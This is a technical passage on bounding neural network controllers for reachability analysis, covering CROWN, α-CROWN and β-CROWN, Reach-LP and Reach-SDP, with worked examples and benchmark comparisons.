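The lines require pre-activation bounds, which back-substitution can also compute by treating each hidden neuron as an output. Like the linear programs, this proceeds layer by layer. Each layer needs its own pass back to the input, so the running time grows with the square of the number of layers. Zhang and colleagues give it as proportional to L²N³ for L layers of N neurons. For an ACAS Xu network, five passes, each covering a whole layer, replace the 500 linear programs for the hidden neurons.

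The procedure works for any activation function that can be bounded by a line above and a line below, including tanh and sigmoid. Zhang and colleagues found that these functions added only about 20% to the running time. The researchers could certify a classifier with more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one CPU core, even though each certificate required bounding the network repeatedly to find the largest safe change to an image.

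### The example over [−2, 2]

The example policy is u = h₁ − h₂, with h₁ = relu(x) and h₂ = relu(x + 1). The upper lines are the same as in the linear program:

h₁ ≤ 0.5x + 1 and h₂ ≤ 0.75x + 1.5

For an upper bound on u, h₁ has a positive coefficient and takes its upper line, while h₂ has a negative coefficient and takes its lower line, a(x + 1). This gives

u ≤ 0.5x + 1 − a(x + 1).

A slope of 1 gives u ≤ −0.5x, which is at most 1 over the box. A slope of 0.5 makes the x terms cancel and gives u ≤ 0.5.

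For a lower bound, h₁ takes its lower line, ax, and h₂ takes its upper line, which gives

u ≥ ax − 0.75x − 1.5.

A slope of 0 gives u ≥ −0.75x − 1.5, which falls to −3 at x = 2. A slope of 0.75 gives u ≥ −1.5.

| Lower slopes for h₁ and h₂ | Lower bound | Upper bound | Range over the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | −0.75x − 1.5 | 0.5x + 1 | [−3, 2] |
| 1 and 1 | 0.25x − 1.5 | −0.5x | [−2, 1] |
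| 0.75 and 0.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 | [−1.5, 0.5] |

The top row is no better than interval arithmetic, and the bottom row equals the LP bounds. The true range is [−1, 0].

CROWN's own rule uses the middle row, choosing the slope that leaves the least area between the lower line and the ReLU's graph. That area is al²/2 + (1 − a)m²/2, which is linear in a, so one of the two extreme slopes always minimizes it. The rule therefore sets a = 1 if m ≥ −l, and a = 0 otherwise. With this rule, Zhang and colleagues could certify image changes up to 26% larger than Fast-Lin could.

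The rule treats each neuron separately, so it can miss the slopes that are best for the output, as it does here. But the slopes that give the narrowest range don't always give the most useful affine bound. At x = 2, the bound u ≤ −0.5x gives −1, the policy's output, while u ≤ 0.5 is 1.5 too high. This difference matters when a reachability analysis uses the affine functions themselves instead of only their extremes.

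### Why the best slopes match the linear program

The agreement with the LP bounds follows from duality. One way to prove a bound on the objective of a linear program is to multiply each inequality by a non-negative weight and add the results. Solving the dual program gives the weights that prove the best bound, and by strong duality this bound equals the original program's optimum.

In the example, the triangle for h₂ has two lower edges, h₂ ≥ 0 and h₂ ≥ x + 1. Multiplying the first inequality by 1 − a and the second by a, then adding them, gives

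h₂ ≥ a(x + 1),

which is CROWN's lower line. Choosing a slope therefore amounts to choosing how to divide the weight between the triangle's two lower edges. Any division proves a valid bound, and the best one proves the LP bound.

For a slope a, the upper bound's maximum over the box is 2 − 3a when a is at most 0.5, attained at x = 2, and a when a is above 0.5, attained at x = −2. This maximum is smallest at the optimal slope, a = 0.5, where both expressions equal 0.5.

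The same holds in deeper networks. *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) uses the result of Salman and colleagues that the slopes correspond to dual variables of the linear program. If the pre-activation bounds are fixed, the tightest bound that any slopes can give is the LP value. The best slopes generally differ between outputs, and between the upper and lower bounds on the same output.

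Kern and colleagues note that, under mild conditions, back-substitution finds the same bound as an LP solver given only the same two lines for each neuron. The difference from the full triangle program's bound therefore comes entirely from the choice of slopes.

### Optimising the slopes with α-CROWN

Xu and colleagues search for good slopes with gradient descent, the method also used to train neural networks. Their approach became known as α-CROWN, where α stands for the slopes and is unrelated to the constant α in the affine bound. The program computes how each slope affects the final bound, moves all the slopes slightly in the direction that tightens it, and resets any slope that leaves the range from 0 to 1.

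In the example, a starting slope of 1 for h₂ gives an upper bound of 1. With a step size of 0.25, the slope and the bound both fall to 0.75 and then to 0.5. A different step size could overshoot, and gradient descent is not guaranteed to find the best slopes in a deep network. But every slope it tries gives a valid bound, so the program can stop at any time and keep the best bound found so far.

α-CROWN can even produce tighter bounds than a linear program that someone has built with poor pre-activation bounds. To see how, add a second layer to the example with one neuron, g = relu(h₁ − h₂ + 0.5), and let the output be v = −2g. For a lower bound on v, the negative coefficient means that g takes its upper line, whose height depends on l and m.

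| How the lower bound on v is found | l and m for g | Lower bound on v |
|---|---|---|
| Back-substitution with all lower slopes equal to 1 | −1.5 and 1.5 | −3 |
| Linear program with the same l and m | −1.5 and 1.5 | −2.5 |
| Back-substitution with the best slopes | −1 and 1 | −2 |
| Exact values | −0.5 and 0.5 | −1 |

The linear program improves the final bound but keeps l and m fixed, because treating them as variables would make it nonlinear. α-CROWN recalculates l and m from the slopes at every step, so better slopes in the first layer also lower the upper line for g. On a real network, Xu and colleagues found that α-CROWN soon gave a tighter bound than a linear program built from unoptimised pre-activation bounds. A new linear program built from the improved bounds was slightly tighter still. In the small example, this new program would also give −2.

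The comparison is therefore with a linear program that uses quickly computed pre-activation bounds, as most verifiers did at the time. α-CROWN is still subject to the limit that Salman and colleagues found for methods that relax one neuron at a time.

All the steps are differentiable, so an engineer can also compute gradients with respect to the network's weights and use them to train a controller to have tight bounds. Li and colleagues trained a controller for a two-dimensional quadrotor this way and report that it was five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples.

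### Splitting neurons with β-CROWN

Bounds tighter than those from the triangle relaxation require splitting neurons into on and off cases, as a mixed-integer solver does. Branch and bound can do this using back-substitution instead of a linear program. It bounds the output in both cases, keeps the worse bound, and splits another neuron if that bound is still too loose.

In the example, splitting h₂ again makes the lower bound exact. The bound comes from the case where h₂ is on, in which a slope of 1 for h₁ gives u ≥ x − (x + 1) = −1.

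Splitting h₁ works less well. In its off-case h₁ is 0, and the upper line for h₂ gives

u ≥ −0.75x − 1.5.

The formula for a box puts the minimum at x = 2, where the bound is −3. But h₁ is on at x = 2, so that state doesn't belong to this case. Plain back-substitution uses the split to set h₁ to 0 but still minimizes over the whole box, including states where x is positive.

β-CROWN fixes this by adding the condition x ≤ 0 to the bound with a multiplier. For any b ≥ 0, the term bx is zero or negative whenever x ≤ 0, so adding it to a lower bound keeps the bound valid in this case:

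u ≥ (b − 0.75)x − 1.5

Setting b = 0.75 raises the minimum from −3 to −1.5. Akinwande and colleagues explain that β-CROWN optimises these multipliers together with the slopes. Here the result only matches the LP bound from before the split, so splitting h₁ does not improve the lower bound. Verifiers use rules to avoid such splits. Xu and colleagues score each unstable neuron by estimating how much splitting it would improve the bound, then split the one with the highest score.

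Some combinations of splits are impossible, such as h₁ on and h₂ off in the example. An LP solver detects that this case is infeasible, but plain back-substitution does not. It sets u = x and returns the range [−2, 2]. Xu and colleagues prove that branch and bound with back-substitution can therefore fail to reach an answer even after splitting every neuron, so they call an LP solver to check for impossible cases when the search gets stuck.

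The multipliers can also expose an impossible case. With b₁ for the condition x ≥ 0 and b₂ for the condition x + 1 ≤ 0, the lower bound becomes

u ≥ x − b₁x + b₂(x + 1).

Choosing b₁ = 1 + b₂ leaves u ≥ b₂, and b₂ can be as large as we like. No real output can exceed every number, so the case contains no states and the verifier can discard it.

### Speed and tightness in practice

α-CROWN and β-CROWN both suit graphics processors (GPUs), which are fastest when they perform the same arithmetic on large amounts of data. Back-substitution consists of matrix multiplications and choices between two lines. These operations follow the same order for every box and every case, so a GPU can process thousands of them together. A simplex solver, by contrast, goes through a sequence of steps in which each depends on the last, and the sequence differs from one problem to the next. According to Li and colleagues,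 one backward pass takes about as long as computing a gradient during training, and a GPU can handle tens of thousands of boxes at a time.

Xu and colleagues compared their GPU method, which optimised slopes but did not yet use β-CROWN's multipliers, with verifiers that solve a linear program for each case. Each test problem was to determine whether small changes to an image could make a classifier choose a particular wrong label. The table shows averages per problem, with a time limit of one hour, and includes the strongest LP-based verifier they tested.

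| Network | LP-based: time | LP-based: cases | GPU method: time | GPU method: cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, hard problems | 1,255 s | 968 | 634 s | 96,755 |
| Wide | 1,642 s | 389 | 375 s | 53,481 |
| Deep | 1,846 s | 196 | 82 s | 1,439 |

On the hard problems for the base network, the GPU method needed 100 times as many cases as the LP-based verifier but took half the time, because each case took about 7 milliseconds instead of 1.3 seconds. Its advantage was greatest on the deep network, where it timed out on 1.6% of problems, compared with 18.4% for the LP-based verifier.

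Akinwande and colleagues (2026) describe α-CROWN's bounds as competitive in tightness with those of LP relaxations, while remaining efficient on GPUs. They also note that such bounds may be too loose to prove a property without branch and bound. A better choice of lines can still make a large difference when the activation functions are smooth. On a network that uses swish, a smooth relative of ReLU, Kern and colleagues certified 76 of 100 images with their shifted lines, compared with 47 for α-CROWN.

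Optimising the slopes still takes a lot of computation compared with a single pass. In 2026, Kern and colleagues measured the difference on four CPU cores, using 100 images of handwritten digits and networks with six layers of 500 neurons.

| Activation function | Certified before optimisation | Total time | Certified after optimisation | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 27 | 16.3 s | 33 | 3,185 s |
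| Tanh | 10 | 18.5 s | 20 | 3,579 s |

Optimisation doubled the number of certified images for tanh but took nearly 200 times as long. In the same time, plain back-substitution could have bounded almost 200 smaller boxes for each original one. A GPU would shorten the times, but anyone analysing a controller over many boxes would still have to decide where to use the computation.

Kern and colleagues list the combined tool, α,β-CROWN, as the winner of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition every year from 2021 to 2025. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams competed on 16 regular and 9 extended sets of benchmarks. The organisers ran the tools on hardware of equal cost, and the teams had to fix their settings before seeing the final test problems. The seventh edition,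 held in Lisbon in 2026, was again meant to compare the tools' speed and scalability (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

These wins are good evidence that back-substitution with branch and bound works at scale, but they measure whether a tool can prove or disprove a given property in time. A reachability analysis may instead need a single good affine bound over a box, and a verifier can prove many properties without producing one.

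### Getting the coefficients from the software

Users of α,β-CROWN can obtain the affine bounds directly. In the tutorial by Li and colleagues, the user writes the policy as a module in PyTorch, a widely used library for neural networks, specifies the box and calls the function `compute_bounds`. By default, this returns only a lower and an upper number for each output. With the option `return_linear_bounds=True`, it also returns two matrices and two lists of constants that satisfy

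A_l x + b_l ≤ f(x) ≤ A_u x + b_u

throughout the box. If f is the policy, A_l and b_l are Φ and β, and A_u and b_u are Ψ and α. For the one-dimensional example with CROWN's slope rule, they are A_l = 0.25, b_l = −1.5, A_u = −0.5 and b_u = 0.

The software normally refines its bounds through branch and bound for up to 360 seconds. The tutorial's example limits this to 30 seconds and 100 iterations. Setting the maximum number of iterations to 1 skips the refinement and returns the plain CROWN bound. The module can also contain the system's equations of motion, and the coefficients then bound the next state instead of the control input.

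## Imposing the bounds on the control input: the forward step

The exact problem for one step is to maximise or minimise a coordinate of x' subject to

x' = Ax + Bu + c, u = π(x), and x in the box.

Only the equation u = π(x) is nonlinear. These methods remove it, treat u as a free variable, and require only that u satisfy the bounds computed for the policy, so everything that remains is linear.

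The deletion is sound because the policy's real output satisfies the bounds at every state in the box. Every real pair of state and control input therefore remains a solution, though the deletion may add others, so a computed maximum can be too high but never too low. The extra solutions pair a state with a control input that the bounds permit but the policy would never output there, so the result depends on how closely the constraints tie u to x.

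### Three ways to constrain u

A constant control constraint applies the same limits, such as the LP bounds or the extremes of an affine bound, to every state in the box. An affine control constraint requires Φx + β ≤ u ≤ Ψx + α, so the permitted range for u depends on the state. The full LP encoding includes the relaxed network in the linear program, with the hidden neurons as variables and their triangle relaxations as constraints.

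The table counts variables for a quadrotor with six states, three control inputs and a policy with 64 hidden neurons. The counts assume that each neuron's weighted sum is substituted into its inequalities. Giving the sums their own variables would add another 64.

| Form | Variables | Constraints on u |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 6 + 3 = 9 | 6 fixed limits |
| Affine | 6 + 3 = 9 | 6 inequalities in x and u |
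| Full LP encoding | 6 + 3 + 64 = 73 | 3 equations and up to 192 inequalities for the neurons |

Computing a box around the next states of this quadrotor requires solving 12 optimisation problems, two for each coordinate. All three forms are small enough for a solver, but the difference in size adds up over many boxes and time steps.

### The same example with each constraint

The one-dimensional example has x' = x + u and π(x) = relu(x) − relu(x + 1). From the box [−2, 2], the true set of next states is [−2, 1].

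With the LP bounds, u can be anything from −1.5 to 0.5, so the next state can be anything from −2 − 1.5 = −3.5 to 2 + 0.5 = 2.5. Using the exact output range, [−1, 0], narrows this to [−3, 2], which is still too wide because the range allows u = −1 at x = −2, where the policy outputs 0.

Now take the affine bounds u ≥ −0.75x − 1.5 and u ≤ −0.5x, which come from a lower slope of 0 for the first neuron and 1 for the second. Adding x to both sides gives

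0.25x − 1.5 ≤ x' ≤ 0.5x.

Over the box, the left side is at least −2 and the right side is at most 1, so the result is exactly [−2, 1].

| Constraint on u | Range of u over the box | Next states |
|---|---|---|
| LP bounds | [−1.5, 0.5] | [−3.5, 2.5] |
| Exact output range | [−1, 0] | [−3, 2] |
| Affine, with CROWN's own slopes | [−2, 1] | [−4, 1] |
| Affine, with slopes 0 and 1 | [−3, 1] | [−2, 1] |
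| Full LP encoding | [−1.5, 0.5] | [−2, 1] |

The affine pair that gives the exact answer has the widest output range in the table. The slopes that give the narrowest range, 0.75 and 0.5, produce the constant bounds −1.5 ≤ u ≤ 0.5, which make the set of next states twice as wide as the true one. Tuning the slopes to tighten the output range can therefore make the reachable set much looser. The slopes should be tuned to tighten the limit on x + u instead, which with α-CROWN requires including the equations of motion in the function it bounds.

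The full LP encoding gives the bounds [−2, 1] without any choice of slopes. Its errors occur in the middle of the box, while the extreme next states come from x = −2 and x = 2, where the triangles meet the ReLUs' graphs. By the duality argument for CROWN's slopes, back-substitution can match the full encoding if it bounds x' directly and optimises the slopes separately for each limit. Sharing one affine pair across all the limits may give looser bounds, because slopes that suit one coordinate of x' may not suit another.

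An affine constraint is at least as tight as the constant constraint made from its extreme values, but separately computed constant bounds can tighten it further. In the third row, the affine bound allows −4, while the LP lower bound is −3.5. A linear program can include both constraints, which together give [−3.5, 1].

### The bounds apply only inside their box

The affine bounds above are valid for x between −2 and 2 and can be false elsewhere. At x = 4 the policy outputs −1, but the constraint u ≤ −0.5x requires u to be at most −2. A program that used this constraint without limiting x would exclude the real control input and could certify an unsafe system as safe. The program must also require x to lie in the box for which the bounds were computed.

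In a single forward step, the bounds are valid because the box they were computed over is the set of starting states. Reusing them at later steps to save time can be unsound. Suppose an engineer computes the next states with the LP bounds, gets [−3.5, 2.5], and applies the affine pair from [−2, 2] at the second step. At x = −2.5, the pair requires u to be at least 0.375, but the policy outputs 0. Reuse is sound only if the new set lies entirely inside the old box; otherwise, the bounds need recomputing.

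The full LP encoding fails differently outside its box. At x = 4, the first neuron's triangle requires h₁ ≥ 4 and h₁ ≤ 3, which is impossible, so the program excludes the state without warning. Backward analysis needs even more care because the states are unknown in advance, and a box containing them is needed before the policy can be bounded.

### Control limits

Real actuators have limits, and a system usually clips the network's output to them. If the network's raw output is v and the limits are u_min and u_max, Hu, Fazlyab and colleagues (2020), in *Reach-SDP*, write the clipping as two extra ReLU layers:

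w = relu(v − u_min) + u_min

u = u_max − relu(u_max − w)

The first line raises v to u_min if it is too low, and the second lowers the result to u_max if it is too high. The extended network calculates the clipped control input exactly, and any of the bounding methods can process this network. In the full encoding for the quadrotor, the extension adds one variable per control input, bringing the total to 76.

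Bounding the raw output and adding u_min ≤ u ≤ u_max as a separate constraint is unsound. Suppose the raw output is v = x on the box [0, 2], and the control limits are −1 and 1. At x = 2, the bounds on the raw output require u = 2, but the upper limit requires u ≤ 1. No control input satisfies both, so the program excludes x = 2, even though the real system can be in that state and would apply u = 1.

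In the ReLU version, the lower limit has no effect on this box, so u = 1 − relu(1 − x). The upper line for the ReLU gives u ≥ x/2. The upper bound on u depends on the slope of the ReLU's lower line. A slope of 1 gives u ≤ x, which allows u = 2 at x = 2, while a slope of 0 gives u ≤ 1. Everett and colleagues recommend a slope of 0 for both clipping neurons so that the bounds never exceed the control limits.

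This choice can remove the constraint's dependence on the state. If the policy might hit both limits within the box, zero slopes reduce the affine constraint to u_min ≤ u ≤ u_max. A linear program can keep the dependence by including the bounds from several slopes at once. In the example, u ≤ x and u ≤ 1 together give the exact upper limit.

### Sensor noise and disturbances

A controller usually receives a measurement y = x + ν instead of the state x, where ν is sensor noise with known limits. The bounds on the policy must then hold over the box of possible measurements, which is the box of states widened by the noise limits. Because the affine bounds are functions of y, the linear program either includes ν as another variable or uses its worst-case value.

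For noise between −0.1 and 0.1 in the example, the measurements lie in [−2.1, 2.1]. The same slopes as before give

−0.738y − 1.55 ≤ u ≤ −0.5y + 0.05.

Under these bounds, the highest next state is 1.1, from x = 2 and ν = −0.1, and the lowest is about −2.15, from x = −2 and ν = 0.1. Here the noise only loosens the bound. The true set is still [−2, 1] because the policy's output is flat around both states.

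Disturbances such as wind add a term ω directly to x'. The worst case in a given direction has each noise term at its upper limit if its coefficient in that direction is positive and at its lower limit if the coefficient is negative. In the formula printed by Everett and colleagues, the limits of ω are instead based on the signs for the control inputs, which may not even give the right number of entries. An implementation should use the signs of ω's own coefficients.

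### Reach-LP

Reach-LP, the method of Everett and colleagues, encloses the next states in a polytope, a region with flat sides called facets. Each facet is defined by an inequality ax' ≤ b, where the row of numbers a sets the facet's direction. The engineer chooses the directions, and the method finds a value of b for each. A box is the special case where the directions are the positive and negative coordinate axes.

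For one direction, the quantity to maximise is

ax' = aAx + aBu + ac.

The row aB has one entry per control input, giving how strongly that input moves the system in direction a. The forward step replaces each input with its affine upper bound if the entry is positive and its affine lower bound if the entry is negative. This gives the worst permitted control input at every state and removes u from the problem, leaving an affine function Mx + n to maximise over the current set. Each facet then requires one small linear program with only the state variables.

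The cart from the start of the report, with p' = p + v + u/2 and v' = v + u, shows how this works. Suppose its position p lies between 1 and 2, its velocity v lies between −0.25 and 0.25, and the policy satisfies

−0.5p − v − 0.1 ≤ u ≤ −0.5p − v + 0.1.

For the highest next position, u has coefficient 1/2, so it takes its upper bound:

p' ≤ p + v + (−0.5p − v + 0.1)/2 = 0.75p + 0.5v + 0.05 ≤ 1.675.

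For the lowest next position, the direction is −p'. The coefficient of u is −1/2, so u takes its lower bound, which gives p' ≥ 0.575. In the next velocity, v cancels, which leaves v' between −0.5p − 0.1 and −0.5p + 0.1. The table compares these results with those from the constant constraint −1.35 ≤ u ≤ −0.15, whose limits are the extremes of the same affine bounds.

| Constraint on u | Next position | Next velocity |
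|---|---|---|
| Constant | [0.075, 2.175] | [−1.6, 0.1] |
| Affine | [0.575, 1.675] | [−1.1, −0.4] |

If there is a wall at position 0.5, only the affine constraint proves that the cart does not touch it at this step. The policy brakes harder when the cart is moving faster, and the constant constraint loses that relationship.

Extra facets can cut off the corners of the box. The box allows p' − v' to be as large as 1.675 + 1.1 = 2.775. Adding a facet in the direction of p' − v' lowers this bound to 2.675. The coefficient of u in that direction is 1/2 − 1 = −1/2, so the maximum occurs when u is at its lower bound. In the experiments of Everett and colleagues, more facets gave tighter sets, and the running time was proportional to the number of facets.

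When the current set is a box, even the small linear program is unnecessary, because the formula for the extremes of an affine function over a box applies directly to Mx + n. The formula gives the same sets as a solver, and it cut the time from 0.229 to 0.017 seconds on a cart-like system and from 2.375 to 0.110 seconds on a quadrotor.

Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2023), in *Interval Reachability of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, reach the same calculation from continuous time. They follow the edges of a box as it moves, and for a linear system simulated with a small enough time step, their sets are identical to those from Reach-LP's closed form. In continuous time, only states on a face of the box can push that face outward. They compare three ways to use this fact:

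- apply the policy's output range over the whole box to every face
- compute affine bounds once for the whole box and evaluate them on each face
- run CROWN again for each face

For ReLU networks, they prove that each method in this list gives sets at least as tight as the one before it. Running CROWN for each face takes one run per state variable at each time step, while the other two methods need only one run per time step.

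### Reach-SDP and the early experiments

Reach-LP was a faster alternative to Reach-SDP, which Hu and colleagues described as the first method based on convex optimisation for linear systems with neural network controllers. Reach-SDP describes each ReLU with the constraints h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h² = zh, which together are exact. It also relates every pair of neurons:

(hⱼ − hᵢ)² ≤ (hⱼ − hᵢ)(zⱼ − zᵢ)

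This holds because the ReLU never decreases and its slope never exceeds 1. In the one-dimensional example, the inequality becomes (h₂ − h₁)² ≤ h₂ − h₁, which restores the link between the two neurons that is lost when each has a separate triangle.

A linear program can't include quadratic constraints, so Hu and colleagues look for a weighted sum of them that proves the bound for each facet. They find the weights by solving a semidefinite program, a kind of convex optimisation problem whose unknowns include matrices. For the quadrotor policy above, the matrix in the main constraint has 77 rows and columns, and there is a weight for every pair of neurons, so the computation grows quickly with the size of the network.

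Hu and colleagues tested the method on a double integrator, which has the same equations as the cart, and on a quadrotor. They trained each policy to imitate model predictive control, a method that repeatedly plans a sequence of control inputs and applies the first. For the double integrator, they proved that every state with position from 2.5 to 3 and velocity from −0.25 to 0.25 reaches a small region around the origin within six steps without violating its limits. They also proved that the quadrotor reaches a target region within one second.

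In 2021, Everett and colleagues compared the methods on the double integrator, using a policy with two hidden layers of five neurons each. They measured error as the area of the computed set divided by the area of the smallest box around simulated states, minus 1. Some versions split the starting set into 16 smaller boxes.

| Method | Time | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Constant bounds from CROWN | 0.023 s | 654,556 |
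| Reach-LP | 0.017 s | 1,590 |
| Reach-LP, 16 boxes | 0.263 s | 34 |
| Reach-SDP | 42.57 s | 207 |
| Reach-SDP, 16 boxes | 670.26 s | 12 |

The methods in the top two rows both use CROWN's affine bounds and take about the same time. Making the constraint depend on the state reduced the error by a factor of about 400, which is the clearest experimental evidence that the form of the constraint matters.

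On a single box, Reach-LP was about 2,500 times faster than Reach-SDP by the times in the table (the paper's caption gives 4,000), and its error was almost eight times as large as Reach-SDP's. Everett and colleagues summarise Reach-LP with 16 boxes as five times less conservative than Reach-SDP, in 150 times less computation, but that comparison runs Reach-SDP on only one box. With 16 boxes each, Reach-SDP was still tighter, though it took more than 11 minutes. The earlier conference version, *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Everett, Habibi and How, 2021), reported a tenfold reduction in conservatism in half the computation time.

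The difference in speed grew with the policy's depth. For a policy with ten hidden layers of five neurons, Reach-SDP took more than 800 seconds and Reach-LP less than 0.75. Reach-LP also computed 12 steps (1.2 seconds) of a quadrotor's flight, with sensor noise and disturbances, in 0.11 seconds. On a model of part of the International Space Station with 270 state variables and three control inputs, it took about 25 seconds. These results showed that the forward step could be fast, but having many state variables does not necessarily make a system hard for this method. With a box and the closed form, each extra state variable mainly adds two more sums, while a larger range of states makes the policy itself harder to bound.

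### Repeating the step

An analysis of several steps needs new bounds on the policy over each new box. In the one-dimensional example, this gives the following sets.

| Constraint on u | After 1 step | After 2 steps | After 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| True set | [−2, 1] | [−2, 0] | [−2, −1] |
| Full LP encoding | [−2, 1] | [−2, 0] | [−2, −1] |
| Affine, with slopes 0 and 1 | [−2, 1] | [−2, 0] | [−2, −1] |
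| Affine, with CROWN's own slopes | [−4, 1] | [−4, 2] | [−4, 1] |
| Exact output range | [−3, 2] | [−4, 2] | [−5, 2] |
| LP bounds | [−3.5, 2.5] | [−5.54, 3.54] | [−8.31, 5.31] |

With the LP bounds, a larger box makes the neurons' triangles larger, which loosens the bounds on u and makes the next box larger still. Everett describes this compounding of error as a basic difficulty of analysing a network in a feedback loop. Even the exact output range gives sets that keep growing to the left, although the real system never goes below −2. With an obstacle from −4 to −2.5, none of the constraints in the bottom three rows would prove safety.

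In the row for CROWN's own slopes, the box alternates between [−4, 1] and [−4, 2]. The box after one step lies inside the box after two, but it produces a larger set of next states. On [−4, 1], CROWN's rule chooses a lower slope of 0 for the second neuron. On [−4, 2], it chooses 1, which happens to suit this system better. This also limits the theorem of Jafarpour and colleagues. Its proof assumes that each neuron's bounding lines tighten as the box shrinks, which is guaranteed with fixed slopes but not with CROWN's rule.

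### The wrapping effect

Errors can accumulate even if the policy's bounds are perfect. Suppose the cart's policy is exactly u = −0.5p − v, so its upper and lower affine bounds coincide. The closed loop is then

p' = 0.75p + 0.5v and v' = −0.5p.

The real system settles quickly, and the area of the set of possible states shrinks by a factor of four at every step.

The starting box again has p between 1 and 2 and v between −0.25 and 0.25, so it extends 0.5 on either side of its centre in position and 0.25 in velocity. After one step, the new box extends 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.5 in position and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 in velocity. The boxes move towards the origin, but each is the same size as the first.

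Each box is the smallest that fits around the image of the previous one. This image is a slanted parallelogram, so the corners of the box contain states that the cart can't reach, and the next step treats those states as starting points. Tighter bounds on the policy can't remove this wrapping effect. A polytope with well-chosen facets fits the parallelogram better, but computing the policy's bounds still requires a box around the polytope, and suitable facet directions become hard to find as the number of states grows. Hu and colleagues also use ellipsoids, which require no choice of facets and scale better to many states.

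### Keeping several steps in one program

The alternative is to put several steps into the same program. For two steps, the variables are x₀, u₀, x₁, u₁ and x₂, and the constraints are

x₁ = Ax₀ + Bu₀ + c and x₂ = Ax₁ + Bu₁ + c,

together with the starting box for x₀ and the bounds on u₀ and u₁. The program maximises or minimises a coordinate of x₂ directly. Because x₁ must come from an actual x₀ in the starting box, the extra corners around the intermediate set are no longer available as starting points.

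For the cart with the exact affine policy, the sets extend this far on either side of their centres:

| Steps | One step at a time: position, velocity | All steps together: position, velocity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5, 0.25 | 0.5, 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.5, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.5, 0.25 | 0.0625, 0.125 |

After three steps, the joint program's box is eight times narrower in position.

The bounds on u₁ still have to hold for every possible x₁, so a box for x₁ is needed before writing the joint program. This box usually comes from running the single-step analysis first. The joint program should also include the box as a constraint on x₁, for the same reason as in a single step. If the joint program yields a smaller box for a later step, recomputing the policy's bounds over that box can tighten them.

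Joint constraints help only as far as they connect one step to the next. With the exact output range as a constant constraint, the one-dimensional example gives x₂ = x₀ + u₀ + u₁, where u₀ and u₁ can each take any value from −1 to 0. The resulting range for x₂ is [−4, 2], the same as when the steps are computed one at a time. An affine constraint or the full encoding would keep the connection between the state and the control input at each step.

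*Polyhedral Enclosures* (Akinwande, Sidrane and colleagues, 2025) calls the stepwise method "concrete" and the joint method "symbolic". *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2022) uses the same terms and notes that the stepwise method would add no error if each intermediate set were exact. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) describes the stepwise method as the common choice and calls the joint analysis of all the steps "one-shot" reachability.

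The joint program grows with each step. For 12 steps of the quadrotor, affine constraints need 114 variables, 78 for the states and 36 for the control inputs. The full encoding adds 64 variables per step, one for each neuron, for a total of 882. A linear program of this size is still manageable, but an exact encoding also needs a binary variable for each unstable neuron at each step, and the number of possible on-off combinations multiplies with each step.

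Some methods compromise by analysing a few steps jointly, enclosing the result in a box, and repeating. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) does this so that each program contains only a few copies of the policy, though error still passes from one group of steps to the next. Akinwande and colleagues also leave out parts of the model that can't affect the coordinate being bounded. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026), which studies controllers with memory, sets a limit on the complexity of the joint description and replaces exact ReLUs with triangles to stay within that limit.

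## Backward analysis: which states lead to an obstacle

Backward analysis starts at the obstacle and computes the states from which the system hits it in one step, then in two steps, and so on. If the starting set overlaps neither the obstacle nor any of these sets, the system can't hit the obstacle within the number of steps computed. The sets depend on the obstacle and the policy but not on the starting set, so a single computation can check any number of starting sets. A single forward computation can likewise check any number of obstacles. Everett and colleagues note that the better choice depends on whether the engineer knows the starting set or the obstacle in advance, and on how often each one changes.

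### Why a network can't run in reverse

Reversing a step is easy when there is no network. In the one-dimensional example, x' = x + u gives x = x' − u, so a range for the next state and a range for the control input together give a range for the current state. With a policy in the loop, u depends on the x we are looking for, so we would have to work backwards through the network to find x. *Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Loops* (Rober, Everett and How, 2022) gives two reasons why this fails.

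The ReLU outputs 0 for every negative input, so an output of 0 could have come from infinitely many inputs. The example policy outputs u = −1 for every state x ≥ 0, so from u = −1 we can infer only that x ≥ 0.

The other is the weights. A neuron with weights 1 and 1 computes 2 from the inputs (2, 0), (0, 2) and infinitely many other pairs. A layer's weight matrix may be singular or not square, in which case it has no inverse. Some researchers have designed invertible networks, but a method that required them would exclude most existing controllers.

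The exact set can also have a complicated shape. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2023), in *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Systems Using Hybrid Zonotopes*, computed such sets for a network with 12 hidden neurons that models a pendulum's motion. The states from which the pendulum reaches a rectangular target in exactly five steps form a union of 31 polytopes.

### Bounding the policy before knowing the states

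The methods in the previous section bound the policy over a box of states. In backward analysis the states are the unknowns, so Rober and colleagues get the box from the control limits.

Two sets matter here. The backreachable set contains every state from which some control input within the limits leads to the target. The backprojection set contains every state from which this particular policy leads to the target. The policy's own control input is one of the permitted ones, so the backprojection set always lies inside the backreachable set. (Terminology varies. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* uses "backward reachable set" for what is here the backprojection set.)

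The method has three steps:

1. Ignore the network and compute a box around the backreachable set.
2. Bound the policy over that box, for example with CROWN.
3. Compute a box around the states from which some control input within those bounds leads to the target.

The network only runs forwards, in step 2, so it doesn't matter that it has no inverse. The method works with any network that CROWN can bound.

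Steps 1 and 3 each solve two linear programs per state coordinate:

upper limit of xₖ = maximum of xₖ

lower limit of xₖ = minimum of xₖ

In step 1, the constraints are

Ax + Bu + c in the target set, and u_min ≤ u ≤ u_max.

In step 3, they are

Ax + Bu + c in the target set, Φx + β ≤ u ≤ Ψx + α, and x in the backreachable box.

These are linear programs only if the target is convex with flat sides, so an engineer would enclose an irregular obstacle in a box or cut it into convex pieces.

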